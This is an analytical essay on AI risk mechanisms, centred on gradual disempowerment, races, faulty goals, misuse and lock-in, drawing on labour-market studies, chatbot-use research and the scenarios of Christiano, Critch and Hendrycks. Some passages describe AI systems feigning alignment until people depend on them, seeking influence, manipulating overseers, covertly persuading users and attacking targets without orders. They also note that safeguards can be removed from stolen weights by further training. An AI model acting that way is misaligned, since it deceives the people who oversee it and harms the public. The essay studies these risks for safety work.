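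Income that does not go to workers still goes to people, mostly as owners. A falling labour share shifts economic power from workers to owners, which many people consider bad, but it does not by itself shift power to machines. It still matters to the theory of gradual disempowerment because most people own little, so their work is their main source of leverage.

### Fewer first jobs

Studies of hiring bear more directly on AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of American firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of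 young people in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the other three groups. The gap was 15% in the data to July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed.

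The best evidence that AI is involved in the fall in young workers' employment comes from data on how people use Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help them do the tasks themselves. A general rise in interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. One possible explanation is that AI replaces the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring, while making older workers' practical experience more valuable.

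Other findings in the same paper weaken the case:

- When the researchers took account of how many workers in each occupation had been to college, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from 18% to 9%. The pandemic may have harmed graduates' education, which would be a rival explanation. But AI is also best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect.
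- Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. Their position relative to the least exposed has fallen by about 30 percentage points since mid-2020, and the first 13 points only undid the boom.
- In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 2 percentage points, small enough to be chance. The payroll data showed 13 points for the same period.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say plainly that they have not estimated what AI caused.

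Findings from other studies are mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that others have found similar effects on the hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released in the last weeks of that year, so any decline that began earlier must have had another cause too. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in young workers' share of new hires.

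A weak job market could also explain part of the gap. In the payroll data, hiring rates have fallen since 2022 for workers of every age, in both more and less exposed jobs, and a slowdown hurts people looking for their first job more than people who already have one. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect because too little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of it.

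A shortage of first jobs is also not in itself a loss of human influence, but it could lead to one if people who never get a first job never gain the experience that now protects older workers. In twenty years, fewer people might then be able to tell whether an AI had done the work properly.

### Are competitors forcing firms to adopt AI?

None of these employment figures shows why firms adopt AI. Genre and Parpais (2026) give some indirect evidence from a survey of about 7,000 French firms by the Banque de France, the country's central bank. At the start of 2026, 67% of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, but only 31% of those firms had seen any gain in productivity. When firms named the main obstacle to using it more, 38% cited a lack of uses for it.

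Prices are better evidence of competitive pressure than adoption, because firms might adopt a tool before it is profitable if they fear falling behind, or if it is cheap and their staff want to try it. In the shipping example, rivals that rely on AI undercut the firm that does not. The firms in Genre and Parpais's survey expected larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment, but they did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. If they are right, adopters will keep much of the gain as profit for now, and a firm that prefers to keep people in charge can survive. They may be wrong, especially if newcomers charge less than they expect.

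### Handing judgement to chatbots

People can also give up influence over their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Losing a skill does not count by itself. For example, someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer find her way by the stars still goes where she wants.

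Transcripts rarely show what a person values or does next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, using Claude itself to rate each conversation. The most common severe problem, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, which they consider a conservative figure for a large chatbot, that would be about 76,000 cases daily.

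Milder cases were much more common in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some people asked for a verdict on their partner and accepted it without question. Others had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, and a few later regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Clear signs that people had acted against their values in this way appeared in only 0.018% of conversations. The true figure is probably higher, since someone who regrets a message may not return to tell the chatbot.

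The problem seems to be growing. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the personal subjects where it was already high. But the mix of people who rate conversations may have changed over the year, or they may have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

Users' ratings could be a source of the competitive pressure described in the theory. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with disempowering potential than to conversations in general. Approval was above average even when a user had apparently come to believe something false, but well below average when the user had acted against their own values or judgement. A company that trained its chatbot to maximise approval could therefore encourage dependence, and a more cautious competitor might lose customers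 to it.

Sharma and colleagues tested one step in that process. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, a program that predicts which of several replies people would prefer. The researchers used one to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, and its choices did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. This preference model was trained to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, which may explain why it lacked users' preference for replies that agree with them. A preference model from a less careful company might produce different results.

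The study also has no good baseline. People asked friends, priests and astrologers what to do long before chatbots existed, but nobody has a record of those conversations to compare with the study's 1.5 million. The study shows that some people hand over decisions they would rather have made themselves, but it can't show whether they do so more than they used to.

Sharma and colleagues suggest how such small surrenders could add up. People will probably have to compete with other people who use AI before they have to compete with independent AI systems. If people who use AI produce more work, they could win customers and audiences even when that work expresses values they don't hold, and human values could lose ground. This would be value erosion in the full sense, but it is still a hypothesis.

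### Can AI change what people believe?

Laboratory evidence that AI can change opinions is strong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared leading models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Over nearly 20,000 conversations, the models moved people's views about 5 percentage points more than the experts did, and persuaded people to give more real money to charity. Their advantage came largely from how much information they could supply.

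Some of this influence lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and that 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. The preprint *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but that attempts to make them more confident had no such effect.

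These experiments all assigned people to a conversation about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. The study divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

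Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Even if only two fifths of the larger effect lasted a month, as in the earlier experiments, about 8 points would remain. The covert chatbot probably had so little effect because most people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into a political argument.

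*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a similar point about the world outside experiments. Every campaign and intelligence agency can now use a tool that persuades better than the best people, so we should expect to see results, but Tadepalli finds none. This is a fair challenge, although successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect.

These results are more reassuring about elections than about values. A chatbot that argues against whatever each user already thinks pushes people in opposite directions, so much of the effect cancels out. The effect would not cancel out if a chatbot pushed a billion users the same way, and a single point can decide a close vote. People also start open conversations about subjects they care about. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave her husband is much closer to the group whose opinions moved by 21 points than to the one whose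 opinions moved by 1.

Neither kind of experiment shows a change in values, which people hold for much longer and apply to far more decisions than a view on one economic policy. The experiments also don't show the selection that the theory predicts, in which ideas spread because machines reproduce them easily, whether or not anybody tries to persuade. To test that, researchers would have to follow particular ideas for years and compare how they spread with and without AI.

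### The case that people set the pace

Some of the theory's critics would expect the slow, uneven effects seen so far. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without acting as independent agents. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will.

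Medicine is their main example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years because regulators want to know whether a drug is safe. The French survey fits this view, since most firms have the technology but fewer than a third of those have gained from it. Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks that are easy to check and its progress on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. If people remain necessary for such work, they keep the leverage that the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts they will lose.

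A defender of the theory could accept nearly all of this. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and it may still have left the people who lived with it worse off. Slow change helps only if people use the time to respond. More importantly, competition threatens many of the things that slow AI down. For example, a rule that a person must approve every loan protects human influence but costs the bank money. If rivals in other countries drop the rule, the bank will press its own government to do the same.

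Kapoor and colleagues call existing institutions a source of stability but say they need serious reform. They want society to invest much more in resilience, its ability to withstand harm. They also want to remove some of the obstacles, for instance by finding faster ways to test drugs, and they criticise people who defend the status quo for its own sake. They therefore disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mostly about whether institutions can choose which obstacles to keep while under competitive pressure. The French firms' expectations about prices suggest that this pressure is still mild, at least in France.

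### Telling erosion from ordinary change

Every finding so far also fits ordinary technological change. Labour's share was falling before generative AI existed, machines have often taken over the work of beginners, and each new medium has brought new ways to persuade people. Earlier technologies did some harm, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that people could generally move to other work, because human abilities are so broad, and real wages rose. The theory of gradual disempowerment predicts that people will lose this option. If AI keeps improving, the evidence from the next few years should therefore fit one account better than the other.

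| What to watch | If this is ordinary change | If influence is eroding |
|---|---|---|
| Young workers in exposed jobs | New kinds of work appear and hiring recovers | The gap widens and spreads to experienced workers |
| Workers' share of income | It steadies when the investment boom ends | It keeps falling, fastest where AI replaces most work |
| Firms that keep people in charge | They hold their share of the market | They lose business to similar firms that do not |
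| Chatbots that return decisions to the user | They keep their users | They lose users to more compliant chatbots |
| Governments that rely less on taxing wages | They respond to voters as before | They respond less |

The first two comparisons are the easiest to make because the data already exist. They are also the easiest to misread, since a recession could widen the gap for young workers and a change in tax law could move the labour share. Comparing firms would be far more informative because it would measure the selection directly. It is harder, though, because companies seldom publish how many decisions they leave to AI, and well-run companies may adopt AI early but grow for other reasons. Researchers could separate the effect of AI from that of good management by studying a rule that forced some firms to keep people in charge and exempted otherwise similar ones, such as firms just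 below a size limit.

A reversal would be especially good evidence against erosion. If a city found that its AI system was handling benefit claims badly and permanently returned the decisions to its staff despite the cost, that would show people still had the power to change course. If many cities wanted to do this but none could afford to, or if their staff no longer knew how to decide claims, the loss of human influence would be much harder to explain as ordinary change.

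## How do the three mechanisms act on one another?

Each of the three mechanisms can make each of the others more likely, so a remedy for one may ease the others or make them worse. Value erosion can also make a small fault in an AI's goals last much longer. For example, a city that has lost the staff who know how to decide benefit claims will struggle to notice when its AI starts deciding them wrongly.

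### Races and faulty goals

A race leaves less time to get an AI's goals right. Suppose a laboratory's new model has eight serious faults, and every three months of testing removes, on average, half of those that remain. After a year of testing, the expected number of faults left is one half. If a rival's announcement pushes the laboratory to release the model after three months, the expected number is four, even with the same staff and methods.

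Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe how a race can do harm when a hurried research team, at a company with a weak safety culture, mistakes a general improvement in ability for an improvement in safety. The mistake is easy to make because a model that understands instructions better often looks safer. But the team's work brings more capable models sooner and its rivals speed up in response, so everyone has less time to learn how to control these models.

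Fear of faulty goals can also speed up a race. Suppose a government's advisers put the chance that their own AI will escape control at 10%, and the chance that a rival's will at 20%. If the rival won't pause, and the world ends up with whichever AI is finished first, pausing seems to double the risk. The rival's advisers may reach the reverse estimates, because they too know their own precautions better than foreign ones. Both governments then speed up because each believes it is safer to finish first.

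An AI that goes wrong could start a war between states that both want peace. In the British test of July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. If an agent attacked a rival state's power grid without orders during a crisis, the government responsible for the agent would find it hard to prove that it had not ordered the attack.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines a similar accident, which he calls a flash war. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each sets its system to answer any attack with total destruction. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In another version, people make the final decision, but the faulty system misinforms them and the outcome is the same. A more reliable detector would make this war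 less likely, but so would a policy that prevented one false alarm from triggering annihilation.

### Trust and dependence

Making AI trustworthy can speed up value erosion. Suppose a bank employs loan officers because its AI occasionally makes bizarre decisions. Once researchers fix the fault, the officers cost a lot and catch almost no errors, so the bank dismisses them, and its competitors do the same. The AI does exactly what the banks want, but twenty years later hardly anyone knows how to judge a loan. Better AI removes one of the practical reasons for keeping people involved, although it would be perverse to keep AI unreliable to protect the officers' jobs.

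It may also remove warnings. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano suggests that people may not take expensive precautions until they have seen a clear failure. If they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one.

Dependence on AI also makes a faulty goal more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI that passes every safety test, earns its users' trust and spreads until shutting it down would be extremely disruptive, and only then begins to pursue aims people would not approve of. In the usual account of a treacherous turn, the AI waits until it is strong enough to win, but here people's dependence gives it much of that strength. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore advise against using AI where switching it off would be very disruptive or impossible, as in critical infrastructure.

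Competition could also change goals that were initially sound. People first want money for what it buys, and some come to want it for its own sake. Hendrycks and colleagues think something similar could happen to an AI that keeps learning after its release. If extra computing power repeatedly helped it finish its tasks, it might start to value computing power for its own sake. If such systems also won more business, a goal that no developer chose would spread. This is speculative, and it doesn't apply to systems that stop learning before release, but developers have commercial reasons to build systems that keep learning.

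### A public that can no longer stop a race

Races speed up value erosion most directly in war. An army that requires an officer to approve every strike may lose to one that lets its weapons strike without approval, just as the shipping firm loses to rivals that let AI run the business.

The effect can also run the other way, with people's loss of influence over the state prolonging the arms race. Suppose most voters in a country want a treaty to slow AI development, but the treaty would cut the state's revenue from AI companies. If the state no longer needs its people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, it can ignore them. If its rival is in the same position, the race may continue even though most people in both countries want it to end.

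Crowds and newspapers have sometimes pushed governments towards war rather than restraining them, so a government that needed its people less would also be freer to make an unpopular peace. But its leaders might lose control too. Christiano describes commanders who give an order to a heavily automated military and find that nothing happens. Leaders in that position could no longer stop a race or a war even if they wanted to.

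### Getting what can be measured

Two well-known scenarios are hard to assign to a single mechanism. The first part of *What failure looks like* starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from those that are not. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because there is no quick way to test whether the help was good. Machine learning will help with both, but Christiano expects it to help far more with winning votes.

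Society then gets more and more of what it can measure. Police forces use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. At first they may do this by preventing crime, but eventually they do it by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Companies raise their profits by manipulating customers and gaining influence over regulators. Investors still try to use their profits to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

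For a while, people notice these problems and respond with better measures and new restrictions. As the systems become more complex, correcting them becomes too difficult for people, so they hand that work to AI as well and judge it by some other measurable result. Christiano expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for some time.

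This is a goal failure because every system pursues a proxy objective that leaves out something important. It also involves competition. Christiano thinks some states may try to slow the process down but will quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

The police example helps to separate the effects of poor measures from those of competition. A city normally has one main police force, so its measures can go wrong without any competitor. Independent surveys of crime victims would be a better measure and might prevent the harm. Competition matters more later, when people can see the problem but would fall behind their competitors if they gave up the systems that cause it. Easing the competition would then help only if enough people still understood what had gone wrong and chose to act.

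Christiano presents the scenario as a result of failing to make AI do what its users intend. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Whittlestone co-wrote, instead uses it as an example of a risk with structural causes, because competent and well-meaning people hand over control to stay competitive. The two accounts describe different parts of the same causal chain.

In the second part of his essay, Christiano describes a more sudden catastrophe. Training tries out a huge number of possible systems and keeps the ones that score well. A system that sought influence could score well, because good performance is a way to gain influence. Like an AI planning a treacherous turn, it would cooperate until society became too dependent on automation to recover from a widespread failure. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster could set off a chain of breakdowns, and people would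 be unable to regain control.

Christiano does not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Influence is useful for many different goals, which could make them common. But developers change systems gradually, so a system might learn roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything from seeking influence. He also sees no clear distinction between a system whose proxy has broken down completely and one that was never pursuing the proxy.

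The process resembles value erosion because in both cases selection favours whatever is good at spreading. Christiano says his concern applies whether the selection happens inside one computer or across an economy. The practical difference is that a developer can change what its training rewards, but no single company can change what the market rewards.

### The production web

The other difficult case is Critch's "production web", a scenario in which companies begin to use AI assistants that recommend better business decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all their work, and companies that automate less fall behind. Highly automated firms in mining, construction, manufacturing and other industries trade with each other until they need nothing from outside the group. Within a few years, software and robots replace most of their human workers, who receive generous severance.

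Each company now roughly aims to maximise production, though nobody fully understands what goals its software has learned. Goods are plentiful, and so cheap that it is hard to bring a legal case against the companies. Even their directors can't tell whether the machines are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone understands the danger, the companies are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Industry eventually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need to live but machines do not.

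Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and some countries loosen their rules to attract the new companies, so stricter countries have to follow or become less important. In the fastest, automated organisations reach deals with almost every major company in about five months and win people over with free houses. Critch's main point is that every version ends the same way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who leads. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

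Critch likewise thinks that shutting down or correcting one AI company would not be enough, because another would take its place. He gives two compatible explanations of the catastrophe. Many separate systems each contributed to it, so one remedy is to give all of them a strong preference for human survival. Competitive pressure also rewarded every step away from human control, so another is to reduce that pressure and help the companies cooperate. He considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary.

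### Which mechanism is the root?

Christiano doubts that competition could produce this ending if each AI did what its owners wanted. The owners of an automated firm need food and oxygen, so if these became scarce, an AI that served the owners would work as hard to secure them as to build factories. The firm could compete as fiercely as any other and still hand its profits to its shareholders when they asked. He thinks the obvious explanation for why the shareholders in the story end up with nothing is that the machines were misaligned.

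He also thinks that looking after people would cost too little to decide the competition. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income, while a small group reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the small group's share of the economy falls by only about a third by the time everyone else's wealth has grown 10,000-fold. Even at 50% growth a year, reaching that point would take about 23 years, which leaves some time to agree on a tax. But the gap would keep widening after that.

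Critch replies that alignment is a matter of degree, and that competition reduces it. A company's directors might at first meet regularly with its AI chief executive to correct its decisions. When rivals move faster without such meetings, the directors tell the AI to carry on alone, even if it warns them that its decisions will suit them less well. Every company's board would prefer that all the companies kept the meetings. Small errors can also add up. If each decision independently has a 99.99% chance of being acceptable to the directors, there is only a 37% chance that 10,000 decisions will all be acceptable.

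Christiano regards a system that keeps its directors happy while drifting away from what they really want as a standard example of misalignment. So he and Critch disagree partly about where one mechanism ends and another begins, but they also give different advice. Critch would have more new researchers work on cooperation between companies and states, because companies already have strong reasons to make AI do what they want. Christiano thinks alignment work is the easier way to reduce the danger, and that much of the work on cooperation would look similar with or without AI.

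Carl Shulman raises another objection to the production web. A few great powers control most of the world's economy, and they regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their leaders had honest AI advisers, they would learn that the current course was going to kill everyone, including them. The leaders would then have as strong a reason to cooperate as they have to avoid nuclear war, and there are few enough of them to reach a deal. Critch worries that each step towards automation would be too small to prompt them to negotiate.

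Shulman's objection is convincing about extinction, but less so about a gradual loss of influence. A president warned that everyone will die has an urgent reason to negotiate, but can leave a successor to deal with a warning that voters will have somewhat less say in thirty years. Good alignment therefore seems likely to prevent the deadly end of Critch's story, though perhaps not the earlier part, in which people grow richer and have less control.

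### Why shares of the total risk mislead

Arithmetic makes it hard to single out one root cause. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe from goal failure is 30% with a race and 10% without one, and the chance of a race is 50%. The total chance of such a catastrophe is then 20%, and preventing the race would halve it to 10%.

Solving the goal problem completely would remove all of the danger, and preventing the race would remove half, so the shares add up to 150%. A list of catastrophes by type would hide the race's contribution, because every one would count as a goal failure. Counting the catastrophes that happen during a race would exaggerate what preventing it would achieve. They account for 15 of the 20 percentage points, or three quarters, but some of them would have happened without the race.

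Whittlestone and her co-author reach a similar conclusion without the numbers. They describe structure as a way of looking at any risk, rather than a separate group of risks, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. They suggest asking how much a particular risk would fall if the incentives changed, and how that compares with the effect of other remedies.

The answer also depends on which other remedies are in place. The table adds two kinds of safety research to the example. One halves the danger with or without a race. The other reduces it from 10% to 2% if developers have time to use the results, but does nothing during a race.

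| Safety research | Race as likely as not | Race prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% |
| Halves the danger in every case | 10% | 5% |
| Works only without a race | 16% | 2% |

With the first kind of research, preventing the race lowers the risk by 5 percentage points instead of 10, because less risk remains. With the second kind, preventing the race lowers it by 14 points, because it also lets developers use the research. An estimate of how much a treaty would help is therefore incomplete without an assumption about what safety research will have achieved by then.

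The example assumes that the race itself causes the difference between 30% and 10%. But races may be more likely when AI is improving unusually fast, and fast progress is itself dangerous. A treaty that ended the race but not the fast progress might then reduce the danger only to, say, 15%.

### What each remedy does to the other mechanisms

The links between the mechanisms give most remedies side effects.

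| Remedy | Faulty goals | Races and first strikes | Value erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work on alignment | Reduces the problem directly | Prevents some accidents, but can encourage risk-taking | Helps people defend their interests, but encourages them to delegate more |
| Verified agreements between states | Give developers more time | Reduce the problem directly | Help only if they also cover ordinary automation |
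| Limits on automation | Keep people able to notice and correct faults | May leave a country behind if its rivals don't join | Reduce the problem directly |
| A single controlling project | Gives more time, but makes one mistake far more serious | Ends the race if it succeeds, but may provoke an attack first | Stops the selection, but risks lock-in |

Alignment work has the widest benefits, because treaties and laws are much harder to enforce on systems that nobody can control. It also gives people a better chance of copying the strategies of competitors with worse values. Its side effects depend on how people respond. Developers may take more risks with safer technology, and the bank may dismiss its loan officers. An AI that always obeys its owner would also help an owner who wanted to seize power.

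Verified agreements help most with arms races, and the same inspections could also help with faulty goals. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that countries including the United States, Britain and China build a shared off-switch for AI, which would let them quickly shut systems down around the world in an emergency. Building it would require much more monitoring of AI development, which would also help states check that others were keeping their promises. But the design would have to be symmetric, because a switch that let one country shut down only its rival's systems would be a weapon and a reason to strike first. The switch would also become less useful as societies grew more dependent on AI, because governments would hesitate to use it if hospitals and food supplies would stop working too.

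An agreement between a few governments about their largest AI projects would do little for the shipping firm, because its competitors use ordinary commercial software. To help the firm, countries would need limits on automation, such as rules that keep people in charge of certain decisions. These limits help with faulty goals only if the people can judge for themselves. In the version of the flash war in which people made the final decision, their involvement gave no protection because they had no independent evidence of an attack.

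Some remedies are meant to make competition benefit people. Critch endorses Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for market-like competition to find the best ways of regulating AI, which might help regulation keep pace with the technology. This could improve safety if regulators succeeded by preventing harm. But if they succeeded by attracting the most companies, they might compete to be lenient, and their success would be a poor measure of safety, like the flawed proxies in Christiano's scenario.

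A single project that controlled all of the most powerful AI would reduce competition the most. With no rival close behind, its developers could test for as long as they liked. Like Bostrom's singleton, it could stop the selection that erodes values, but at the risk of lock-in. The most dangerous period might come before the project was finished, when other states would have the strongest reason to sabotage it.

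Several countries could run the project together, each with a veto over major decisions, and the project's powers could expire on a fixed date. That would make lock-in less likely, but it would bring back some of the rivalry the project was supposed to end. Each partner would have to trust that the others weren't secretly building their own AI, and that the project would give up its powers on the agreed date.

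## What does the three-way division leave out, and how do other classifications compare?

Suppose the people running a single worldwide AI project refused to give up its powers on the agreed date. The result could be a permanent dictatorship, even though their AI did what they wanted and there were no rivals to start a race or erode human values through competition. This case has no obvious place in the division into harmful goals, races and value erosion. Also hard to classify are a terrorist who uses AI, an accident at a careless laboratory, and a well-meant decision that fixes mediocre values in place forever.

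One way to judge whether such a case needs its own category is to ask whose behaviour or what condition would have to change to prevent the harm.

### Deliberate misuse

In March 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. Hendrycks and colleagues begin the discussion of malicious use in their overview of catastrophic risks with this attack, because the cult hoped to bring about the end of the world. A group with the same hope and an expert AI assistant might do far more damage. It would not need a race or a slow change in society, and it could succeed even if almost everyone else was careful.

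Giving an AI good goals may not stop terrorists from using it. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but someone who obtains a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can often remove these safeguards with further training, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans. The model can then be used for whatever its new owner wants. To prevent this, developers have to keep dangerous abilities away from dangerous people by guarding the weights, vetting users and watching for suspicious requests.

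Misuse needs its own category, separate from faulty goals, because work on faulty goals can make misuse more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A machine that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want something terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that alignment need not have this effect in principle, but that preventing misuse will also take other measures, especially good governance.

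### Seizure of power by a small group

A would-be dictator also misuses AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues' category of malicious use includes surveillance and censorship used to concentrate power. As with a terrorist, the cause is a person with harmful aims using a tool that obeys. But the defences against terrorists don't work against a president or the head of an AI company, who already has access to the model and may be in charge of the people guarding it. Defending against such leaders requires limiting what one person can order without anyone else's consent.

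The four areas of risk in the DeepMind plan leave out a developer that uses its own AI to seize power. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent, which doesn't cover a developer acting on its own intent. The AI isn't misaligned, because it is doing what the developer wants, and it isn't making a mistake. Nor is the harm structural by their definition, since it wouldn't have happened if one person had acted differently. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas are not exhaustive, but this is an important gap in a plan written by a developer.

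Power could also become concentrated without anyone plotting to seize it. In Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, Karnofsky considers a scenario in which AI produces hundreds of years of technological progress in a few months, so a country a few months ahead would effectively have technology hundreds of years ahead. He compares this to the period when a few smallish European states took over much of the world. Evenly matched countries might agree in advance to share their resources and territory, though he doesn't know whether anyone could enforce such a deal.

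Karnofsky fears that people overrate this danger compared with misaligned AI, because they find it more exciting to help the good side win than to prevent an outcome bad for everyone, and because they tend to be overconfident about which side is good. His scenario belongs with races, since preventing it would require changing the rivals' incentives. A deliberate coup belongs with misuse, but as a separate branch with its own remedies, such as laws that divide control of the most powerful systems among several institutions.

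### Organisational accidents

Hendrycks and colleagues treat accidents within organisations as a separate category, and cite Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle disaster as precedents. A laboratory with no competitors and no malicious staff could still leak a dangerous model, or ignore employees who had noticed a problem. Outside audits, better security and several independent layers of defence would help.

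Carelessness of this kind is usually a risk factor, though, because in most of these examples the accident does great harm only in combination with something else. A leaked model kills people only if someone misuses it. The open internet connections in the hacking exercises of 2026 mattered because some of the models would attack real companies if they could reach them.

The main exception is an accident in which everything seems to work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that when a system is very complex and trouble spreads quickly between its parts, minor failures can combine into a disaster that nobody foresaw. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of risks to whole societies, gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from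 many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People were able to reverse the damage, but they might not be if AI systems running power and water supplies failed in a similar way.

Shah and colleagues have a category for simpler mistakes, such as an AI overloading a power line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. They expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from such mistakes much less likely than harm from misuse or misalignment. This is plausible for a single system but less reassuring about normal accidents, because engineers can test each system separately and still miss what happens when the systems interact. The three-way division therefore needs a small additional category for normal accidents, but not one for ordinary carelessness.

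### Lock-in of mediocre values

Sam Clarke's *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* includes what he calls a "lame" future. AI might make it possible to lock in some norms, a voting system or a form of government for a very long time, and the choice might be poor. Clarke places this beside stable totalitarianism, in which a small group uses AI to control everyone else, and value erosion. He uses Toby Ord's terms to describe the lame future as a dystopia that people desire, totalitarianism as one that some people enforce on others, and value erosion as one that nobody desires.

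Karnofsky describes one way to lock in a choice. If people could live as software in a simulated world, whoever built that world could program it to return to an earlier state whenever a particular thing changed, such as who held power or which religion was dominant. The builder could also protect human rights permanently this way, so lock-in is not always bad.

Lock-in is usually an outcome rather than a mechanism, because a dictator or a misaligned AI could also cause it. But the lame future could happen under honest leaders with obedient AI and no rivals, if someone made a decision irreversible before people had thought about it enough. Preventing that future would mean changing that decision, so it needs its own category. The category is awkward to use because people who lock in their values rarely think them mediocre. It is easier to ask whether later generations could undo a decision,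 because people can agree about that even if they disagree about which values are best.

### The dispute over accidents and misuse

Many discussions of AI risk still use only two categories, accident and misuse, despite the structural perspective that Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed in 2019. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that this division is misleading. To him, "accident" suggests that nobody could have predicted the harm, and "misuse" suggests that someone malicious wanted it. He thinks most of the risk comes from neither. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he wrote in the discussion that followed, and he believes hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. But he thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit.

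Several researchers replied that the word "accident" doesn't excuse anyone. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind plan, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" is the word that suggests nobody in particular did anything wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

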